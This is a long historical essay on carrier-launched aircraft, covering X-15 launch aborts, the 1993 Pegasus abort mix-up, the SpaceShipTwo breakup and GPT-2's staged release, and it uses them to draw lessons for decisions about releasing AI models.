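Dropping the rocket aircraft over empty desert limited the harm from the X-1D and X-1A accidents. In both, the bomber survived the first blast and the pilot had time to climb out before the crew dropped the burning or leaking aircraft. These conditions did not help in the X-1-3 and X-2 accidents. The X-1-3 was already on the ground, so its carrier burned with it, and the X-2 exploded too violently for anyone to act.

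At the NASA symposium on the Skyrocket, Butchart described an agreement he had with the pilots he carried about emergencies. Once the rocket pilot was sealed in and satisfied, he threw a switch that lit a "ready for drop" lamp on Butchart's panel. From then on, if either aircraft had trouble, Butchart would drop him. Butchart thought they had saved one pilot by ignoring this agreement and another by keeping to it. The first was presumably Walker, who would otherwise have been dropped in an aircraft with a burst oxygen tank.

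The other was Jack McKay. On 22 March 1956 he was sitting in a Skyrocket under Butchart's B-29, at about 31,000 feet, when one of the bomber's engines quit. Butchart tried to feather the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the wind so that it would stop spinning. It almost stopped, then sped up again. McKay radioed that a valve had broken in his hand and that Butchart couldn't drop him. Butchart tried twice more to feather the propeller, ran out of the fluid he needed to do it, and told McKay he had to go.

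The co-pilot, Neil Armstrong, put the bomber into a dive so that the Skyrocket would have enough speed to fly. Butchart pulled the emergency release handle, which he had watched the crew test at every loading, and nothing happened. He then used the ordinary release switches, and the Skyrocket fell away. Seconds later the propeller flew apart. One blade went through the bomb bay where McKay had been sitting and hit an engine on the other side.

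McKay dumped his propellant and glided down to the lakebed. Butchart and Armstrong landed the bomber with one set of aileron cables cut and the other hanging by a strand or two. The danger came from the bomber, and McKay escaped it in the rocket aircraft despite a broken valve. If the crew had been forbidden to release an aircraft with a known fault, McKay would probably have died.

### The M-21, 1966

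Release could also destroy the carrier. Lockheed built two M-21s to carry a reconnaissance drone, the D-21. The M-21 was a version of the CIA's A-12, a spy plane that flew at three times the speed of sound. The drone rode on the M-21's back and left it at supersonic speed. Gravity pulled a rocket aircraft clear of the bomber that dropped it, but the D-21 had to rise through the air rushing over its carrier.

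On 30 July 1966 Bill Park flew an M-21 to a point 150 miles off California, with Ray Torick behind him as launch control officer. According to an account quoted in Isegoria's *Somehow, both men managed to eject* (2024), a second aircraft flew alongside to film the launch, and a rescue boat waited below. The program had also arranged for the Coast Guard to close off part of Lake Mead for a practice water landing.

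On the fourth launch from an M-21, the drone pitched down after release and broke the carrier in half. *M-21 Blackbird #06941 / #135M* (The SR-71 Blackbird, 2018) attributes this to an unstart, a sudden breakdown of the supersonic airflow into the drone's engine. Both crewmen ejected and landed in the sea, where Torick drowned. According to the same source, his injuries kept him from climbing into his raft, but Roadrunners Internationale's *A-12 ARTICLE 135* says that he opened his helmet visor by mistake and his suit filled with water.

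Flying far out over the ocean had kept the accident away from the public, but the two men were still close to the drone. Kelly Johnson, who ran the project at Lockheed, canceled the M-21 program. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed D-21*, nobody attempted another launch from the back of a carrier.

For AI, the Bell explosions are probably the closer warning, since a model in internal deployment can also do harm before its release.

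## The X-15: how the decision to drop was made, 1959–1968

The X-15 program left the fullest record of crews deciding whether to drop a rocket aircraft. According to *The X-15 Rocket Plane* (Evans, 2020), a flight log compiled from NASA and Air Force records, the program's B-52s took off with an X-15 under the wing 336 times. Twelve of those were planned captive flights. The crews intended to launch on the other 324, but they dropped the X-15 on 199 and aborted 125, or about 39%.

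### Who was watching

A launch panel operator sat on the B-52's upper deck and watched the X-15 on two television screens. One of the cameras had a zoom lens for viewing the tail. The operator also kept the X-15's liquid-oxygen tank full. According to NASA, mechanics added a domed window after the first few flights in case the cameras failed. They also put a second set of oxygen controls beside the window and two steel straps across it in case it blew out. Evans lists six people who did this job. Three of them had worked on the Skyrocket: Stanley Butchart, who had flown its B-29; Jack Moise, the mechanic sprayed with peroxide; and Jack Russell, who had made the burn-away pipes.

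The chase pilot who flew beside the B-52 was one of several. A second stayed below 35,000 feet until three minutes before the drop, then climbed hard to be nearby if the X-15 had to land immediately. A third circled over the lakebeds along the route, and a fourth waited near Edwards. Cargo aircraft had already flown fire engines to the lakebeds. During the flight, one of the cargo aircraft circled halfway along the route, usually carrying a doctor and a rescue team.

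A ground controller, call sign NASA-1, followed the flight by radar and by measurements the X-15 radioed down. Tracking stations at Ely and Beatty, Nevada, covered the route. The controller steered the B-52 to the launch point and corrected the countdown if it ran early or late. The launch position mattered because the pilot might need the lakebed below within a minute. In 1960 the Air Force put a radar beacon on each B-52 because the bomber's fuselage had been hiding the X-15's own beacon from the stations.

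In NASA's *Research-Airplane-Committee Report on Conference on the Progress of the X-15 Project* (1961), Robert Hoey and Richard Day, who planned flights for the program, explained how they chose the lakebeds. They used a simulator to work out how far the X-15 could glide if its engine stopped at any moment. If it stopped 55 seconds after ignition, for instance, the pilot could turn back and reach a point 30 miles from the launch, or carry on to a point 160 miles from it. He was too high and too fast to land on the lake he was passing over. The planners chose the lakes based on these distances, obtained the right to use them, and had crews mark runways on the surface.

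As part of this plan, the pilot had about ten seconds after the drop to light the engine, because further attempts would have used up the height he needed to glide to the launch lake.

### Who could stop the launch

North American Aviation, which built the X-15, first planned to carry it in the bomb bay of a B-36, where the pilot could have moved between the two aircraft in flight, as Bell's pilots had done. In 1957 the program switched to the B-52, which was faster and easier to get spare parts for. The B-52 had room for the X-15 only under a wing, so the pilot had to be sealed in before take-off. If something went wrong, he could no longer climb back into the bomber, as Frank Everest and Joe Walker had done when their rocket aircraft exploded.

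He also had to rely on signals to tell the bomber crew that he was ready, or that he wasn't. In earlier rocket programs, carrier crews had on a couple of occasions dropped a pilot who had just tried to call off the flight. To prevent this, the B-52 pilot had a panel of five lights. Three confirmed that the hooks were holding the X-15. The X-15 pilot lit the fourth when he had set up his systems for launch, and the fifth when he was ready for the countdown to begin. A voice call can get lost on a busy radio, whereas a light that stays dark is hard to mistake for a yes. (Calls to abort could still go wrong, and in 1993 the launch of a Pegasus rocket went ahead after one.)

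Accounts differ on whether the X-15 pilot or the B-52 pilot released the X-15. William Dana, who flew the last X-15 flight, writes in his foreword to the NASA history that the X-15 pilot hit the launch switch, which agrees with NASA's 1964 booklet. But the history also lists a normal launch switch on the B-52 pilot's left console, and an emergency handle near it. Probably both pilots could release the X-15, with the B-52 pilot's controls there for an emergency or a change of procedure.

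In a normal launch, the B-52 pilot had to arm the system and the X-15 pilot had to signal that he was ready, so either could stop the drop by doing nothing. Everyone else could only warn them. Hoey and Day call the pilot "undeniably in complete control of the flight" and describe the ground station's work as monitoring and advice. The controller's advice carried a lot of weight because he could see things that neither pilot could, but the final decision belonged to people who were in the air and would suffer if it was wrong. A bad separation would endanger the B-52 pilot, while the X-15 pilot also faced the risks of the flight that followed. At an AI company, the officer who approves a release has a reputation and perhaps a job at stake, but most of the people a bad release would hurt have no say in it.

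### What stopped 125 launches

| Aircraft | Drops | Aborts | Planned captive flights | Share of intended launches aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 no. 1 | 81 | 59 | 2 | 42% |
| X-15 no. 2 | 53 | 35 | 9 | 40% |
| X-15 no. 3 | 65 | 31 | 1 | 32% |
| Total | 199 | 125 | 12 | 39% |

The early flights had the most trouble. According to the entries in Evans, crews aborted 12 of 26 intended launches from April 1959 to the first week of May 1960. Several things often failed at once, so the reasons overlap. In five aborts, the crew had lost an auxiliary power unit, one of the two small turbines that gave the X-15 its electricity and the hydraulic pressure to move its controls. Four involved the liquid-oxygen supply or its pressure, and three involved a dead radio or intercom. Bad weather stopped one launch. In March 1960 the crew turned back one minute before launch because fuel was leaking and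 the layers of the windshield were separating.

The same systems kept causing trouble. James Love and John Palmer told the 1961 NASA conference that the power units and the propulsion system accounted for most of the time lost to delays up to that October. Weather caused a fifth of the delays but only a tenth of the lost time. These figures include postponements on the ground, so they are only a rough guide to why crews turned back in the air.

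Nobody can say how many of the 125 aborts prevented an accident. An X-15 could not be steered with both power units dead, so some of the early aborts very likely saved the aircraft and perhaps the pilot. But low pressure in the oxygen tank, which prompted other aborts, might have led to nothing worse than an engine that wouldn't start and a glide to the lake below.

At least one abort was unnecessary. Shortly before a launch, a chase pilot reported hydrogen peroxide, the power units' fuel, flowing from a drain. The X-15 pilot shut a unit down to clear the valve, restarted it, felt what he described as "serious vibrations", and aborted. Investigators later found that the chase pilot had been looking at the wrong drain and that the liquid was oxygen from a small, harmless leak. The X-15 pilot had restarted the unit in the wrong sequence, and the only explanation anyone could find for the vibration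 was rough air. Love and Palmer rightly presented this as an expensive muddle, but the crew had acted on a worrying report without waiting to find out if it was true, and they lost one day of flying because it was wrong.

### What the captive phase could find

Aborted flights often revealed faults that ground tests had missed. Up to November 1961, the X-15's automatic stabilization system failed seven times between the B-52's take-off and landing. In six of those cases, people had damaged or miswired something on the ground, but the fault appeared only in the air. The power units had run for many hours on an exact replica of the aircraft's installation, yet they held up more flights than any other system.

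Love and Palmer thought one reason was the cold. Engineers had designed most of the X-15's parts for the heat of high-speed flight, but during a long wait before take-off or launch, the liquid oxygen and nitrogen on board chilled the whole aircraft. In 1961 a change meant to cool some equipment better made the cabin so cold that it failed to hold pressure on six flights in a row. All the parts met their specifications, but the specifications didn't cover those temperatures.

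Testing under the wing was better because the cold and thin air were real, and the pilot was working the controls he would use a few minutes later. The AI equivalent would be to test the finished model with its safeguards running and the tools that users will give it. A developer that tests an earlier version, or the model without its tools, is like the engineers who ran the power units on a replica.

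But the engine stayed untested even under the wing. The pilot could ready it there, but he lit its main chamber only after the drop, so NASA ran the engine on the ground before almost every flight. Jenkins notes in the NASA history that these runs reassured the pilots but also wore out the engines.

### Why a crew could afford to turn back

Each abort in the air wasted more than $100,000, according to Love and Palmer. At that price the 125 aborts cost at least $12.5 million, slightly more than the $12.2 million the Air Force had estimated in 1954 for the whole X-15 project, including a few flights. By the middle of 1963 the program had spent $162.8 million. An abort could also lead to further delays, because most ground checks were valid only for a limited time. If one system needed a long repair, mechanics had to repeat the checks on others that were working.

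The crews could still turn back, partly because they knew the B-52 could land with the X-15 attached. Charles Bock and Jack Allavie, the program's first B-52 pilots, had established this before the first X-15 drop. North American had bolted the bomber's inboard flaps shut to make room, so it had to land unusually fast. At 300,000 pounds it touched down at 172 knots and needed 10,800 feet of runway. On one test landing the drag parachute failed, and the bomber rolled more than 12,000 feet and warped a brake. Bock and Allavie then rehearsed aborted launches on the first flights with an X-15 attached, while Scott Crossfield, in its cockpit, practised dumping propellant using a mixture of water, alcohol and red dye.

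Those trips also showed that carrying the X-15 could damage it. After the third, inspectors found that parts of its upper tail fin had failed and that the metal had separated along 18 inches of one rib. The main cause was rough air from the pylon and from the notch cut in the B-52's wing, though the engineers had worried about noise from the bomber's jets. North American had already designed a stronger tail, which proved adequate.

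Apart from the expense, waiting also did the program little harm. The air at Mach 5 would be the same a week later, and no competitor was about to collect the measurements first. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the X-15 did attract political attention. Newspapers treated it as America's reply, and Vice President Nixon came to its unveiling. But the historian W. D. Kay, quoted in the NASA history, thinks the program was lucky in its timing, because public interest moved on to the Mercury astronauts just as the X-15 settled into routine research.

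The crews kept to their standards until the program ended, after 199 flights. In late 1968, with funding about to run out, they tried repeatedly to make a 200th. Evans records that technical problems stopped them in the air, and a freak snowstorm at Edwards stopped the last attempt.

So far there are only a few well-known cases of an AI company holding back a model, such as Claude Mythos in 2026. Tests for dangerous abilities will sometimes raise false alarms, as the chase pilot did, and a company is more likely to act on an uncertain warning if acting means a week's delay than if it means losing a quarter's sales.

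### Half a Mach number at a time

Permission to drop covered only that day's flight plan, which the pilot had rehearsed in the simulator. The plan usually called for only a little more speed or altitude than earlier flights had reached. *The X-15 Airplane* (Dana, 1992) gives the typical increase in speed as about half a Mach number.

The program began with the captive flight of March 1959 and Crossfield's glide that June. In September he made the first powered flight, using two XLR11s, older and smaller rocket engines of the kind that had powered the X-1. Together they gave nearly 16,000 pounds of thrust. The intended engine, the XLR99, gave about 60,000 pounds but was badly late. Jenkins thinks the delay helped, because it forced everyone to get used to the aircraft before pushing it hard. In its first 20 months the X-15 reached only about Mach 3.5, roughly the X-2's top speed. Six days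 after the last flight with the small engines, Robert White passed Mach 4 with the large one. He reached Mach 5 four months later and Mach 6 before the end of 1961.

Hoey and Day listed what the gradual approach had caught by then:

- At Mach 3.3 the canopy lifted slightly, and hot air burned its rubber seal.
- At Mach 4.2 the side panels buckled because they had heated unevenly.
- At around Mach 5 the skin buckled behind the front edge of the wing.
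- At Mach 5.3 hot air leaked in around the nose-wheel door and did minor damage inside.

They thought any of these could have caused major damage, and might have destroyed the aircraft, if the pilot had gone for the highest speed on his first attempt. Mechanics could repair the damage done at lower speeds and change the part.

Small steps did not always lead the engineers to the right conclusion. They had modified the automatic steadying system to cure a slow rocking motion. On the next trial the X-15 flew well but shook violently as it slid along the lakebed after landing. The engineers concluded that the shaking could happen only on the ground, and fitted a switch that turned the system down when the landing gear came out. Five flights later, on the way back from 170,000 feet, the X-15 shook 13 times a second, and the pilot called it the worst vibration he had ever experienced. The tail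 surfaces were flexing at their natural frequency, and the system's gyroscope was picking up the movement, which the system then fed back into the tail. The surfaces could move only so fast, which limited the shaking. It stopped after the aircraft's speed and height had changed and the system had been turned down slightly.

### After the drop

The release itself could go wrong. The X-15's upper fin sat in a notch in the B-52's wing with about two feet to spare, and the air flowing around the bomber made the X-15 roll to the right as it fell. On the third flight, in October 1959, the automatic control that resisted rolling failed just as the X-15 dropped. The aircraft rolled to 40 degrees, and its fin barely cleared the notch. Crossfield took about seven seconds to level the wings.

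Evans lists 12 emergencies after the drop, or about one in every 17 flights. In all 12, the crew had completed the countdown and judged the X-15 ready. Ten ended with a landing at a lakebed other than the one planned. In another, in April 1962, Neil Armstrong overshot his altitude but got back to Edwards, and the remaining one was fatal.

John McKay's emergency on 9 November 1962 shows how much preparations on the ground could help. (Butchart had dropped McKay from a failing B-29 six years earlier.) His engine lit but would not go above 30% thrust, so he turned back to Mud Lake, the launch lake, about 200 miles from Edwards. He dumped his fuel, but the landing flaps failed to extend and he touched down too fast. The load and a faulty weld broke the left landing gear, and the X-15 veered sideways and rolled over. McKay had jettisoned the canopy, so the aircraft came to rest with its weight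 on his neck, crushing three vertebrae. He was flying again within six months, although the injuries shortened his life. He might well have died if he had not been dropped over a prepared lakebed with help at hand. The checks made under the wing before the drop had not revealed the faults in the engine, flaps or weld.

The third X-15 exploded in June 1960 during a ground test, outside the launch countdown. Engineers were testing the new XLR99 engine on a stand at Edwards, and the aircraft had never flown. A carrier aircraft keeps the engine away from the ground only during the flight, and engineers still have to run it on the ground first to see whether it works. North American rebuilt the X-15 with a more advanced control system, which blended the tail surfaces with the small steering rockets used above the atmosphere. It became the best of the three for very high flights.

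On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams dropped from the B-52 over Nevada in this aircraft, carrying several experiments on a planned climb to 250,000 feet. While the engine was burning, one of the experiments disturbed the electrical supply, which upset the control system and some of the cockpit displays. Dana thinks the problem distracted Adams and may have made him misinterpret other displays. According to Evans, Adams misread an instrument that could show different things depending on its setting. Near the top of the climb, at 266,000 feet, the X-15 began to turn sideways, and Adams didn't correct it. It entered the atmosphere sideways at about five times the speed of sound and went into a spin. It recovered from the spin but broke up at around 65,000 feet, killing him.

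Less than five months earlier, Pete Knight had survived what looked like a worse failure. In June 1967 he was climbing through 100,000 feet at Mach 4 in the first X-15 when he lost all electrical power. Both power units stopped, so he lost his hydraulic controls too. He restarted one unit, though not its generator, coasted up to at least 170,000 feet, and landed on a dry lake in Nevada without electricity. Dana credits Knight's skill and an airframe built stronger than it normally needed to be.

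Nothing in the countdown could have distinguished these two flights from each other or from a routine one. It established that an aircraft was working when it left the bomber. After that, the pilot's safe return depended on the lakebeds, the rescue crews, the strength of the aircraft and what he did in the next few minutes. A test before an AI release has the same limit. It can show whether the safeguards work that day, but a user may find a way around them a month later. The outcome then depends on how quickly the developer notices and whether it can still withdraw the model.

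Emergencies after the drop also became more frequent over the years. By Evans's list, there were five in the first 156 flights, up to the end of 1965, and seven in the last 43, about five times the rate. By then the program had long since met its original goals, and the X-15s were mostly carrying other people's experiments. One of the later emergencies came from a new external fuel tank, and two from low pressure in a fuel line. The aircraft's age may also have contributed, although there were too few emergencies to tell. Paul Bikle, who ran the research center at Edwards, had warned for years that the flights should stop once the X-15 reached its design speed and altitude, because there would eventually be an accident, but NASA kept flying because it considered the aircraft too useful to give up.

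## Pegasus in 1993 and SpaceShipTwo in 2014: conditions set and not kept

X-15 crews turned back 125 times, so their conditions for a drop clearly affected what they did. In two later air launches, someone broke a condition that had been set in advance for good reasons. In 1993 a Pegasus rocket left its bomber after a safety officer had called an abort, and the flight went perfectly. In 2014 a copilot unlocked the movable tail of SpaceShipTwo about 15 seconds too early, and the craft broke up, killing him.

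### The abort that didn't stop the launch

Pegasus is a winged, three-stage rocket that the American company Orbital Sciences dropped from an aircraft to put small satellites into orbit. On 9 February 1993, off the coast of Florida, one hung under the wing of NASA's NB-52B, a bomber that had also carried the X-15. NASA's Wallops Flight Facility in Virginia ran the control room and had overall responsibility for safety. NASA's Dryden center at Edwards flew the bomber, the Air Force's Eastern Range supplied radar and the transmitters for destroying a stray rocket, and a test conductor from Orbital ran the countdown.

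The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out its findings in a *Safety Recommendation* (1993) to the Department of Transportation and in letters with the same title to NASA and Orbital. The condition at issue was the Eastern Range's Special Rule Number One, which required the launch team to abort if the system for destroying the rocket dropped out at any time in the last six minutes before launch.

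The confusion began with a different problem, the bomber's altitude. Wallops's documents set a limit of 43,500 feet for the bomber's safety. Orbital's documents omitted that limit and gave altitude restrictions that contradicted each other. The range safety officer at Wallops had no radio link to the bomber, so he had to ask for its altitude through Dryden's coordinator, call sign NASA-1. They asked about the "altimeter" when they meant the altitude, so the copilot, as most pilots would, read out the instrument's air-pressure setting. He gave his altitude only later. Fernandez and Santana's *Overview of the SCD1/Pegasus Mission* gives the bomber's altitude at the drop as 43,060 feet, above the planned 41,500 feet but within the Wallops limit.

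By then there was a second problem. NASA's *Pegasus/SCD 1 Launch Anomaly Review Committee Final Report of March 1993* (1993) describes an apparent momentary dropout of the command destruct receiver, the radio on the rocket that would pick up an order to destroy it. The special rule required an abort, and the range safety officer called one. But the altitude question had gone on so long that the test conductor confused the two problems. He probably thought the reason for stopping had gone away. Several seconds after the abort, he restarted the launch sequence, and the Pegasus dropped.

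The intercom made his mistake hard to catch. Range safety staff mostly used channels 1 and 10, which neither the test conductor nor NASA-1 was listening to. Talk about operating the bomber was mostly on channels 4 and 12, and of the Wallops staff responsible for safety, only the range control officer was listening to those. The consoles didn't show which channel a voice came from. People at Wallops could sometimes tell by recognizing the speaker, but the Orbital and Dryden staff didn't know the Wallops voices.

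The abort may have been unnecessary. An aircraft can briefly block its own antennas when it turns, and the NTSB recommended that future plans allow for short interruptions of this kind. So the test conductor may have been right that the rocket was fit to fly, but he didn't understand what he was being asked. Dryden could have explained what the special rule would mean in practice, but nobody consulted its staff before accepting the rule, and they didn't know it existed until after the launch.

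### Why a perfect flight counted as a serious incident

The 1993 Pegasus launch put its satellite into orbit and hurt nobody. But the range safety officer had called an abort seconds before the rocket dropped from the bomber and lit its engine. The NTSB judged the launch unsafe because he might reasonably have destroyed the rocket. The debris could have hit the bomber, and despite strong efforts to clear the area, nobody could guarantee that there were no ships or aircraft below.

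Obeying the abort would have carried a risk too. The B-52 would have had to land without flaps, with a live 41,000-pound rocket under its wing. The rocket's internal safety locks would have been working, but the ground crew had removed the external safety pins for the launch. The crew also couldn't have dumped the propellant on the way home, as an X-15 crew could, because Pegasus uses solid propellant.

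The team had time to stop and think. Fernandez and Santana give the launch window as two and a half hours, and the NTSB thought the team could have halted the countdown and considered restarting it. But the people deciding were tired. Sleep researchers found that key staff had averaged 3.7 hours of sleep in the 26 hours before the launch.

Fernandez, who managed the mission for Orbital, and Santana, who ran the satellite program in Brazil, write that the team held "a full dress rehearsal" the day before. The NTSB called the rehearsal disjointed and abbreviated. The team had cut it short so people could rest, and nobody had practised an abort or confirmed who had authority over whom. The lessons Fernandez and Santana drew from the mission included starting the export paperwork earlier and preparing the assembly building properly before a satellite arrives. A team that judges its procedures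 by the flight's outcome will learn very little from a near miss.

The Department of Transportation had licensed the launch about seven weeks earlier, according to the NTSB's *Commercial Space Launch Incident, Launch Procedure Anomaly*. The Board wanted future license applicants to name the people who could abort, hold or resume a countdown, and to put key staff on a common channel before the final minutes. It also asked NASA to study giving the range safety officer a direct radio link to the bomber.

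A last-second abort can work. In June 2001 the same bomber was about to drop the X-38, a prototype lifeboat for the space station, when its flight termination system failed. *Boeing NB-52B Stratofortress*, an eyewitness account, reports that controllers called an abort "at about T-minus nothing", and the bomber brought the X-38 home.

### Thirteen seconds of SpaceShipTwo

Scaled Composites built SpaceShipTwo to take Virgin Galactic's paying passengers to the edge of space. Its carrier, WhiteKnightTwo, released it at about 46,400 feet on 31 October 2014 for its fourth flight under rocket power. The times below come from the NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015).

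| Seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | The rocket motor starts |
| 7.8 | The copilot calls out Mach 0.8, as planned |
| 9.3 | The copilot says "unlocking", at Mach 0.82 |
| 10.4 | Both tail locks are open |
| 11.5 | The tail begins to move |
| 13.0 | The structure begins to break up |
| 23 to 26 | SpaceShipTwo would have reached Mach 1.4, the correct speed for unlocking |

The movable tail, which Scaled called the feather, consisted of the rear third of the wing and the two tail booms attached to it. On the way down from space, the pilots would swing it up 60 degrees to slow the ship and keep it steady. The rest of the time, locks and actuators held it flat. The locks were hooks that gripped steel pins, and the actuators were a pair of air-powered arms that also raised and lowered the feather. The locks and actuators had separate handles, and neither pilot touched the one for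 the actuators.

Unlocking the feather was enough to open it because the air lifted SpaceShipTwo's tail between about Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.0, whereas at higher speeds it pushed the tail down. With the locks open, the feather would stay flat only while the actuators' turning force around the hinge was greater than the opening force from the air and the ship's acceleration. Scaled's engineers had made the actuators strong enough to pull the feather flat again after re-entry. They knew that the loads near Mach 1 would be more than the actuators could resist, and relied on the locks to take them.

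When the locks opened, the force pushing the feather open was already greater than the actuators could resist. That force dipped briefly and then rose again, and the feather started to lift. The nose pitched up violently and the ship folded in half along the hinge. The break-up threw the pilot clear, still strapped in his seat, and he survived with serious injuries. The copilot, Michael Alsbury, died.

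There had been a hint of this on the second powered flight, in September 2013, when Scaled deliberately flew near the limit of what the unlocked feather could withstand. As SpaceShipTwo slowed back through the speed of sound, the air overpowered the actuators and moved the feather 0.8 degrees for less than a second.

### Why anyone unlocked it during the climb

Scaled's procedure was to unlock the tail while the rocket was still burning, so that the pilots would discover a jammed lock before Mach 1.8. Up to that speed, they could shut down the motor and glide home with the tail flat. Beyond it, the ship would climb so high that coming back without the feather would be much more dangerous. Scaled told the copilot to unlock at Mach 1.4 and programmed a warning in case he hadn't done so by Mach 1.5, less than three seconds later.

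The cockpit had no warning for unlocking too early. Four days before the flight, Alsbury had unlocked late in the simulator, set off the warning for that, and discussed the mistake with colleagues. The NTSB thought he might have been anxious to avoid an abort. He was also working from memory and under time pressure, with vibration and acceleration that he had last felt 18 months earlier and that the simulator couldn't reproduce. The pilot was too busy to cross-check the speed and didn't know that Alsbury had unlocked.

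Alsbury would not have learned from the simulator what unlocking the feather early did, because the software didn't model the feather opening by itself. Pilots and engineers told investigators that the danger was common knowledge. But the NTSB found only two documents that had warned the accident pilots about the tail loads, an email from 2010 and a slide from 2011, and neither explained that unlocking early could destroy the ship.

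### A calculation that left out the copilot

Scaled had classed the feather opening during the climb as a catastrophic hazard. In its fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident, Scaled assumed that the crew would open the locks at the right time. On that assumption, the feather could open only if the actuation systems on both sides failed. Scaled calculated that this would happen less than once in a million flights and decided that the design needed nothing more.

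The total risk on a given flight was roughly the chance of the double failure plus the chance that the copilot would unlock near the speed of sound. Scaled showed that the chance of the double failure was below one in a million, and in effect assumed that the copilot would never make this mistake. To meet its own target, it needed a copilot who would make it less than once in a million flights. Alsbury had made 112 simulator runs for this flight without unlocking early. Even if every run had included the step, that record is statistically compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%.

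The program manager told investigators that Scaled had built in no safeguards because it counted on the pilot "to do the right thing" and because redundancy was complex. At the public hearing, which SpaceNews reported in July 2015, board member Robert Sumwalt said that engineers would not accept a mechanical part whose failure alone could destroy the ship, and asked why "a single point human failure" would be acceptable.

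The NTSB gave the probable cause as Scaled's failure to protect against a single human error, and said this failure had made Alsbury's mistake possible. It cited the usual order of preference in safety engineering: design changes, then added safety devices, then warnings, and finally training and procedures. Scaled had relied entirely on training and procedures. The NTSB suggested a mechanical lock on the handle, a message showing the copilot when to wait, or a procedure requiring both pilots to confirm the speed.

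### The regulator's waivers

Federal rules required Scaled to analyze hazards from human error before it could test SpaceShipTwo under rocket power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted a permit in May 2012 and renewed it a year later. FAA staff then reviewed the analysis again and found that it didn't meet the rule. They recommended that Scaled either ask for a waiver or supply what was missing. Instead, in July 2013, FAA managers issued a waiver that Scaled hadn't requested, and issued two more in 2014.

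The FAA's waivers excused Scaled from studying pilot error, partly on the grounds of the company's pilot training. Some of the other precautions the FAA listed were not in use. The first waiver notice described a simulator running 1.4 times faster than real flight, but the recorded team rehearsals for the accident flight ran the climb at normal speed. The notice also described two chase planes, but the accident flight had only one, an aerobatic aircraft with a ceiling of 16,000 feet. The FAA's inspectors could tell Scaled about a breach but had no power to cancel a launch.

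In the FAA's defense, its job was to protect the public, and its managers argued that the gaps in the analysis raised no public safety issue. Nobody on the ground was hurt, although light debris drifted as far as a golf course. Some of the agency's engineers told the NTSB that managers had filtered out questions that seemed to concern only the crew or the mission. The NTSB replied that such questions aren't always clearly separate from public safety, since a design fault that threatens the crew can also threaten people below.

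### Rules, calls and interlocks

The rule "unlock at Mach 1.4" depended on someone remembering it at the right moment, and the Pegasus abort call depended on someone hearing it, connecting it with the right problem and obeying it. An interlock makes the wrong act impossible, whatever anyone remembers or hears. SpaceShipTwo had an interlock that kept the crew from moving the actuator handle until the locks were open, but it did not stop them from opening the locks, which near the speed of sound was enough to destroy the ship. After the accident, Virgin Galactic added an inhibitor that prevents unlocking before Mach 1.4, according to Physics Today's *SpaceShipTwo crashed because feathering system was released early*.

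A launch call is much safer if silence means no, as it did on the X-15. The Pegasus, however, would drop unless the range safety officer got a message through to people who weren't listening to his channels.

Most published conditions for releasing AI models are rules, and a tester's objection to a release is a call. The nearest thing to an interlock is a filter or account check that blocks a request automatically. But an interlock has to act on something a machine can measure, such as airspeed, and OpenAI's test of whether safeguards have sufficiently reduced a risk calls for human judgment. A developer could still build part of the procedure into its systems, for instance by having its servers block customers' access to a new model until two named people have entered their approval. This would prevent a repeat of the Pegasus mix-up, but not the release of a model that both people wrongly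 approved.

SpaceShipTwo also passed every check before its release. Ten minutes before the drop, Alsbury tested the feather locks and confirmed that they would open when he moved the handle. They opened when he moved it a few minutes later, but the actuators could not hold the feather in place without them. An AI developer may likewise release a model with a dangerous ability blocked, then lift the block for some users. The developer should treat lifting the block as a second release with its own check of whether the remaining safeguards can hold without it.

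### When an interlock blocks the right action

Engineers have good reason to be wary of interlocks, because an emergency may require the action that an interlock blocks. An interlock that prevented the release of a faulty aircraft would have kept Jack McKay's Skyrocket attached to the failing B-29 in 1956.

SpaceShipTwo had a similar problem. Its bailout procedure began with raising the feather, so a device that kept the locks shut at every speed below Mach 1.4 would prevent a crew from following that procedure in a slow glide. The designers would need to limit the device to the climb or let the pilots override it. An interlock can also act on a bad reading. Just as Alsbury made his Mach 0.8 call, the cockpit display switched from airspeed to ground speed, and the figure fell from 0.795 to 0.705 because of a headwind.

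Automatic devices can also act when a person can't. After the break-up, the pilot tried several times with one hand to turn on his emergency oxygen, which tests later showed took nearly 58 pounds of force. He failed and then lost consciousness. His parachute opened by itself at about 11,000 feet, which the NTSB thinks probably saved his life.

For the feather, the choice was still fairly easy, because one error was much worse than the other. If an interlock wrongly kept the locks shut during the climb, the crew would see the warning, shut down the motor, glide home and lose a day's flying. If the locks wrongly opened, the ship would break up in less than three seconds. With AI, the two errors can be closer in severity. A filter that wrongly refuses a security engineer may waste only an afternoon, but it could do much more harm if attackers are already inside the network she is defending.

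## GPT-2 and open-weight models: release that cannot be undone

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or an account check after release. It loses that option if it publishes the weights, the model's trained parameters. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs, and it published the weights in stages over the next nine months. This was the first well-known staged release of a language model.

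OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI moved from withholding the full model to what it called a "staged release".

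### What OpenAI studied between the stages

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, describes the delays as time to study the risks and to let researchers and the public adapt. OpenAI gave four research groups early access, some under a legal agreement and others through a secure interface to the larger versions.

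OpenAI's staff looked for misuse on forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but saw no one doing it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that they could not monitor state-backed groups this way. Meanwhile, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could then produce text consistent with each ideology.

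Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed fake news written by GPT-2. They had it continue a New York Times article, picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts, and asked people to rate their credibility. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two largest versions scored around 75%, about the same as real Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away.

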